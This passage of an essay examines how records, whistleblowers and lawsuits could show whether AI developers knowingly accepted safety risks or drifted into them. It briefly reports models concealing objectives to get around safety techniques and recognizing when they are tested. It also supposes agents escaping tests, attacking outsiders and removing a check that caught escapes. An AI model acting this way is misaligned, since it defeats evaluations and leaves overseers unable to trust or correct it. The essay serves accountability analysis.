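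Self-interest can also shape what people sincerely believe. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people filled the same number of envelopes, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one person in each pair with more money per envelope. When the people with the higher rate divided the joint earnings, they kept 59% on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions and still favoured the one with the higher rate, though they no longer stood to gain. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. If managers come to believe in a convenient safety standard in this way, their private papers will look just like those of people who made an honest mistake.

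Committees create a different problem. In another version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, the stranger received the fair payment if at least one member of a group chose it. People became more selfish there too, although nobody in the group lacked information. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024) that this was diffusion of responsibility, because each member could leave the sacrifice to somebody else. GM's committees look more like diffusion of responsibility than wilful blindness, and the evidence for that would be minutes recording a problem that nobody took on.

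To tell chosen ignorance from a tight budget, an investigator could compare the questions a company studied with those it did not. Grossman and Hua report that people often seek information when it does not add to their moral obligations. A company short of money would probably cut research of every kind. If a company instead keeps paying for studies that might increase sales and cancels only those that might reveal injuries, a tight budget is a poor explanation for the cuts.

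### When leaders know about the drift

Suppose the battery company's safety manager tells the chief executive that delivery bonuses have led three departments to skip load tests. The chief executive keeps the bonuses. Nobody has told her that the connector overheats, and she expects no fires. The staff who skip the tests have drifted, but it is less obvious whether she has drifted too or has deliberately accepted a risk.

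Comparing the odds of only two explanations is inadequate in such a case because it leaves out a third, that staff drifted and someone above them let it happen. A specific warning to an executive followed by a public denial fits this third explanation about as well as it fits a plan from the start. The invented ratio of 10 would then be evidence against pure drift but would not help to choose between the other two.

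There is a good argument for calling the chief executive's decision deliberate. She knows that a particular safeguard is failing and why, and she could restore it. Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk, which she can have without knowing which part will catch fire. Workers in Rasmussen's model cannot see the boundary of safe performance, but she has heard from someone whose job is to watch it.

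The opposing view is that an executive can hear about drift without understanding it. The chief executive may have received a similar warning every year, each followed by a year without fires, until the warnings came to seem normal. Vaughan quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky's complaint that critics of organizations see "diabolical plots where there is only drift". *Columbia* counts against the idea that a warning is enough, because few people at NASA seem to have recognized the danger from foam even after the *Challenger* inquiry and Vaughan's book. If any warning about incentives turned later drift into a choice, almost every accident at a company with a competent auditor would be deliberate, and executives would have a strong reason not to hire one.

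This objection holds when a leader has heard only general warnings. Every executive has heard that deadlines can damage safety, so a rule that treated all executives who had heard this as reckless would be useless. The objection is much less convincing once a leader learns that a particular safeguard is failing, understands what it protects people from, and has the time and money to repair it. Leaving it unrepaired is then a decision about other people's safety, even if nobody intended the original decline. That decision may deserve less blame than shipping a battery known to be faulty, because the danger is less certain.

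By this standard, GM's concealment after the spring of 2012 was deliberate, however one judges the ten years before it. The reported emails about monitoring at OpenAI could also meet the standard if the executives who replied understood what the monitoring was supposed to prevent. The battery company's chief executive would be harder to judge if she had kept the bonuses but hired more inspectors. If the inspectors then missed the connector, she may have chosen a poor remedy in good faith. The best evidence would be whether she ever checked that the remedy was working.

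## What AI developers' records, whistleblowers and lawsuits could show

Cigarette makers' private admissions showed that they knew of dangers they denied in public. A similar contradiction is harder to find at AI developers because their leaders often describe grave dangers in public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that if AI companies did not talk about the dangers, they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which had known of dangers and kept quiet.

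In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), went further and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

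### Public warnings as evidence

Lawyers are already using such statements. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that could be catastrophic. Much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of quotations from executives, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and a 2015 prediction by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

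These quotations are limited evidence of deliberate risk-taking. OpenAI had no products in 2015, so Altman's remark cannot show what he knew about one. Hubinger was also talking about the future. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors. Leaders of several competing companies have made similar statements, so the statements cannot show whether a particular company knowingly took a particular risk or drifted into it.

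Public warnings could even be a symptom of drift. If staff have said for years that their product might end the world, and each release has gone well, the warning may come to worry them as little as the phrase "acceptable risk" worried NASA's engineers. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares AI companies' influence over research with the tobacco industry's, but notes that AI leaders do publicize risks. She suggests a more cynical explanation for this, that they may do so partly to present themselves as the only people who can solve the problem.

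Some readers will still think that Hubinger's estimate settles the matter. Someone who believes an industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and keeps working in it, has accepted an enormous risk to other people. That moral criticism is fair, and Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, conceded part of it when he named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue.

But one company's decision should be judged by how much that company changes the risk. If, to use invented figures, closing Anthropic would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, staying open would add about eight million expected deaths, which almost no product could justify. If closing it would instead give the lead to a more careless rival and raise the chance to 10.1%, staying open would prevent about as many. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so executives who sincerely believe the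 second scenario could argue that theirs is justifiable. But that belief is very convenient for them, and a court probably couldn't test it.

A court can decide narrower questions, such as which danger a named person knew about when approving a particular release or test, what evidence that person had seen, and whether the company's claims about its safeguards were true. Public warnings help a little to show what an executive knew, because someone who has often said that AI might escape human control can hardly claim later that they did not understand an alert about escaping agents.

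Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is somewhat more specific than an interview. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. An executive who approved that text could not easily claim a year later to have trusted a good test result without question.

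Still, companies write these sections largely to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits over undisclosed risks, so they have reason to list everything. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company nevertheless played down the danger and mentioned extinction only briefly.

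A warning that presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility would be better evidence. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a filing that said users' data might be misused, when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. If an AI company warned investors that its agents "could" attack outsiders after its staff had logged such attacks, the log would make that routine warning evidence of deception.

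### What each record could establish

AI developers produce many more safety documents than Ford or GM did. No single type answers every question:

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The level of danger at which the company promised to act, and whether it later moved that level | Whether anyone followed it |
| Release sign-off | Who accepted the remaining risk, and when | What that person had read or believed |
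| Evaluation results | What testers had measured before the decision | Whether the people deciding saw the results, and what the tests missed |
| Incident log | When staff first noticed a problem and whom they told | Problems that nobody classed as incidents |
| Board minutes | Whether directors discussed a danger | Conversations outside the meeting |

The records become much more useful when an investigator can put them in date order. Suppose a company's framework requires extra security for any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test. On March 1 a new model scores 58. On March 8 the company raises the limit to 60, and on March 10 an executive signs the release. The sequence looks bad, but the investigator still needs to know why the company raised the limit. If engineers had found that the test gave credit for easy problems, the change may have been sensible. But if someone wrote that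 the April launch was impossible under the old limit, the company probably decided to accept the danger.

Companies have sometimes left room for such changes in advance. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If OpenAI uses that clause, its written confirmation should be one of the first documents a plaintiff requests.

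Privilege will hide some of this, and companies can also deliberately leave fewer records. In August 2024 the judge in the federal government's antitrust case against Google criticized how far the company had gone "to avoid creating a paper trail". Its internal chats had disappeared after 24 hours by default, and employees had copied lawyers into ordinary business emails. He did not penalize Google for this. The case concerned internet search, but Google is also a leading AI developer, and a plaintiff who asks about its safety decisions may find similar gaps if those practices have continued.

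Since 2015, federal judges have been able to tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. That intent is hard to prove, so a company that set its chats to delete automatically years before anyone sued will often avoid the instruction, even if somebody chose the setting with future lawsuits in mind.

Other decisions are never recorded because nobody thinks of them as decisions, and AI may make these more common. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that it could lose visibility into its own operations. If an agent rewrote a test program and removed a check that used to catch escapes, no employee would have chosen that, and perhaps none would have noticed. This would be an unusually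 pure form of drift, and the only evidence of it would be the agent's logs, if the company kept them.

### What departing employees know

Employees can fill some of these gaps if they are free to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to their equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by senior executives including Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI said it had never used this power. It dropped the terms and released former employees from the agreements.

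The affair is a small example of the larger problem. Altman may have signed a long legal document without reading the clause, as busy executives do, so his signature is fairly weak evidence of what he knew. The affair also means that, before mid-2024, a former employee's silence about safety was poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

Two resignations in 2026 attracted far more attention. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He was more guarded in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors in his four months there, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely,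 although he still has equity in OpenAI.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It also pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. This reply barely conflicts with Coxon's statement, because he did not allege that any particular safeguard had failed.

Coxon's most useful first-hand observation, which has had less attention, was that models recognize when someone is testing them. He called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves better when it is being tested, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An executive who knew this and still cited the result to the public as proof of safety would be harder to excuse than one who did not know.

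The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, the critic of OpenAI's trial-and-error method, resigned in October after three and a half years at the company, where he had led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny reports that he also claimed the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

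Robinson's job gives weight to his opinion of the culture, but that opinion does not identify anyone who accepted a specific danger. He may know things that would. For each of the 12 launches, a lawyer could ask him whether a bad test result had delayed the release and whether anyone had asked him to soften a sentence in the report. The lawyer could then check his memory against the drafts. If the wording became more reassuring between the last draft and the published version but the test results had not changed, the person who requested the edit would need to explain why.

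### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger or a violation of the law. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

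The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can investigate. It does not mention journalists or social media. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly inform directors and officers about the reports. Informing directors and officers may matter most for evidence, because their knowledge counts for punitive damages.

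SB 53 would probably have done little for Coxon, who trained models and made his complaint on X, or for Robinson, who published his in The Atlantic. A broader California law protects any employee who tells the authorities, or certain people within the company, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. But a danger can be serious without being illegal, and a "broken" culture is not illegal in itself.

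The European Union's protection is wider. Since August 2, 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to show that it had another reason. However, the directive only covers reports that concern a breach of EU law.

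US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill as introduced would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would bar companies from making them waive that protection. Unlike California's general rule and the EU's, it would also cover reports of some substantial dangers even when no existing law has been broken.

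### What discovery has already produced

The best recent example of a lawsuit exposing AI companies' internal records is a copyright case. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on their articles, and in September 2026 a court unsealed a memorandum in which the publishers quote internal messages. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products were already "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and would become more so. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the alleged copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

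The memorandum does not support the conclusion in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) that everyone at these companies "knew exactly what they were doing". Turley was making a commercial prediction. It is relevant because harm to the market for the original work counts against a fair use defence, but it is not an admission that the copying was illegal. Hecht did address legality and wrote that the plan made a mockery of fair use. But he was one employee at one of the two companies, and his warning matters more if it reached someone who could have changed the plan.

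The publishers' lawyers also chose these lines from a much larger set of documents. Turley may have gone on to recommend paying publishers or told colleagues to hurry. Either would change what readers could infer about his intentions, but they cannot tell from the memorandum alone whether he did either.

Copyright infringement does not require any particular state of mind, but wilfulness raises the maximum damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. For 10,000 articles, the maximum rises from $300 million to $1.5 billion, so the publishers have good reason to look for messages like Hecht's.

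The publishers have also asked the judge to punish OpenAI over missing evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work. OpenAI has an ordinary reason to delete conversations, since its users expect privacy and can delete their own chats. Hiding a search tool, if the publishers can prove it, is much harder to explain as routine. Neither would reveal much about safety decisions. Users' conversations show what ChatGPT told people but not what OpenAI's managers thought, which is what the deleted emails at Philip Morris could have shown about managers there.

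### Consumer suits

State attorneys general are more likely to obtain records about safety. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits against the company on October 14. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists allegations that ChatGPT has assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Iowa's separate claim about testing autonomous agents could produce some of the same documents as California's case over the Hugging Face break-in.

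OpenAI says in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that no system can be perfect. This defense addresses the charge of indifference better than the charge of deception, because a company can work hard on a product's safety and still claim the product is safer than its own tests support.

The states suing OpenAI describe its state of mind in more than one way. The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) includes the phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct". The headline of Waagmeester (2026), *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, reports a claim that OpenAI knew about the harm, while the article's first sentence reports a claim that it should have known. Florida's law covers both, since its civil penalties require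 a "willful" violation, defined as one in which the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A Florida judge could therefore find that OpenAI acted wilfully even if everyone there had drifted into the conduct without deliberately accepting the risk.

The documents may be more useful than the verdicts. Ten state courts, including those in Florida and Texas, will consider similar claims in parallel, and any document that one judge makes public will be available to the other plaintiffs. Until documents are released, the complaints add little evidence. The states rely partly on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers, but repeating a former employee's criticism in eight lawsuits with the same lawyers doesn't make it stronger.

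### Musk's suit and shareholders' rights

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that its leaders had promised him a nonprofit and then built a business. Whether this was fraud depends on whether they meant to keep the promise when they made it. Musk's lawyers obtained private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written in 2017. Such notes are unusually good evidence of what the writer was thinking, because he expected no one else to read them. OpenAI complained that Musk had quoted the notes selectively, and it published longer passages.

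According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint includes a note from the same year: "we've been thinking that maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". A document from a dispute between founders is now evidence in a case about chatbot safety. It helps to show that OpenAI's leaders wanted to make money, but that motive is compatible with both explanations of an unsafe product, deliberate risk acceptance and structural drift.

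Shareholders can also seek internal records. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records before suing if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Many more people could acquire this right once Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising more than $81 billion according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic's founders have enough voting power to run the company more or less indefinitely, so ordinary shareholders may find it easier to inspect its minutes than to outvote its managers.

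Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally see board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and certain other formal records. A court can order further documents only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. Shareholders will usually be unable to get emails between engineers. Inspection is therefore better suited to finding a deliberate decision by the board than a gradual decline in safety lower in the company.

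Directors are personally liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by knowingly ignoring a serious warning or making no attempt to monitor a central risk. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because the board's minutes contained no regular discussion of food safety. If directors of an AI company keep safety out of the minutes for fear of lawsuits, the omission could be used as evidence against them.

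Settlement is the main threat to all these sources. Most documents that companies hand over in discovery never enter the court file, and judges often order the other side to keep them confidential. If the case settles, the lawyers may have to return or destroy them. Anthropic settled a copyright suit by authors for $1.5 billion in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and no trial ever tested what its staff had thought about using pirated books. The outlook differs from case to case:

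| Case | State of mind at issue | Could a settlement keep documents sealed? |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers | None for infringement; knowledge or recklessness for higher damages | Yes, except those already public |
| Florida | Knew or should have known, for civil penalties | Less easily, since state law bars court orders that conceal a public hazard |
| Texas | Intent not required for liability; knowledge can raise the penalty | Less easily, since court rules favour openness even for some unfiled papers on public safety |
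| Eight states | Varies by state, though the suits allege wilful conduct | Yes, unless the states insist on publication |
| Musk | Intent when making the promises, for fraud | Too late for the many documents already public |
| Delaware shareholders | Directors' bad faith | Yes, since companies usually require confidentiality |

The Florida rule applies only if a judge accepts that a chatbot is a public hazard, which the law defines as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. An attorney general who refuses to settle unless the records are published is a more reliable protection. The states insisted on publication when they settled with the cigarette makers in 1998.

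### Whether good records pay

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce the liability of responsible developers, so a company tempted by these lawsuits to write less down would be making a mistake. Their best evidence comes from nuclear power, where researchers who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers found that good documentation of governance could significantly reduce a plant operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was usual. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio, even though few tugs carried one. An AI company is therefore better placed if it can show why it chose its precautions than if it can only say its rivals did the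 same.

Viscusi's mock jurors tended to be harsher on a carmaker that had analysed the risk, but that company had calculated the cost of a safer design and decided against it. Kierans and colleagues have in mind a company that finds a problem and acts on it. Records rightly help a defendant that took the precaution and hurt one that considered and rejected it.

A company may still have a good reason to refuse a precaution, perhaps because it would have cost a great deal and prevented very little. A memo honestly explaining that decision could look as bad in court as a callous one. The company also has to decide what to write before it knows how things will turn out, and may well choose to write little. Voluntary record-keeping seems likely to attract the firms that need it least.

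Kierans and colleagues propose, among other remedies, capping liability for developers who meet a federal standard, as the United States has done for nuclear operators since 1957. This would give companies a reason to document risks, but it would also lower the penalty that an amoral calculator weighs against the gain. Another approach is to keep companies' risk analyses from being used against them in court, as a 2005 federal law generally does for hospitals' reports of medical errors to safety organizations. AI developers might write more candidly under a similar rule, but jurors would lose some of the best evidence of what companies knew.

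Requiring the records avoids both trade-offs, because a company gains nothing by withholding them if doing so is a violation. SB 53 does this in part. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and, when they publish a document with redactions, keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, under which independent auditors would check whether developers keep their own safety commitments. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported that the governor planned to sign it.

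### Records to keep in advance

None of these rules was designed to separate deliberate risk acceptance from drift. A regulator or a conscientious board that wanted to do so could ask for a handful of records, made before anyone knows the outcome:

- **A signed decision for each risky release or test.** It should name the person who accepted the remaining risk, the evidence they read, and the safer options they turned down, with the estimated cost of each. Restarting a test after an incident should need a new one.
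- **Private estimates of the danger.** Several people who know the system should each write down the chance of a specified failure before they discuss it, and lodge the number outside the company.
- **Every version of the safety limits.** Each change should carry a date, an author and a reason.
- **An incident log that includes near misses.** Staff should record what they first noticed and whom they told, even if they think it harmless.
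- **A list of studies the company refused or stopped.** If budget cuts fell only on studies that might have revealed harm, the list would show it.
- **Written objections and the answers to them.** An answer with technical content suggests that somebody considered the warning.

Staff's private risk estimates would probably be the best evidence for telling deliberate risk acceptance from structural drift. Suppose staff give each of 20 tests a 1% chance that an agent escapes, and agents escape from five of them. If 1% had been right, five or more escapes would happen only about once in 730,000 such series, so the staff badly underestimated the risk. But they believed the tests were safe, which fits drift. If they had instead estimated 25%, they would have expected five escapes. An executive who saw the 25% estimates, approved the tests and told the public that the risk was tiny could hardly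 claim ignorance.

People could cheat by recording lower estimates than they believe. Collecting each person's estimates separately makes this harder, because cheats would have to coordinate and outsiders could compare each person's past estimates with what happened. To reveal any later edits, a company could send a regulator a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. The regulator would not see the contents unless a court or an investigation later required it.

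More paperwork can also hide a danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI company could likewise fill in every form and learn nothing, and if it had to sign off hundreds of tests a week, the signatures would soon mean very little. It would make more sense to require full records only where a failure could hurt people outside the company. Auditors could then pick a few decisions at random and question the people who signed them while they still remember their reasons.
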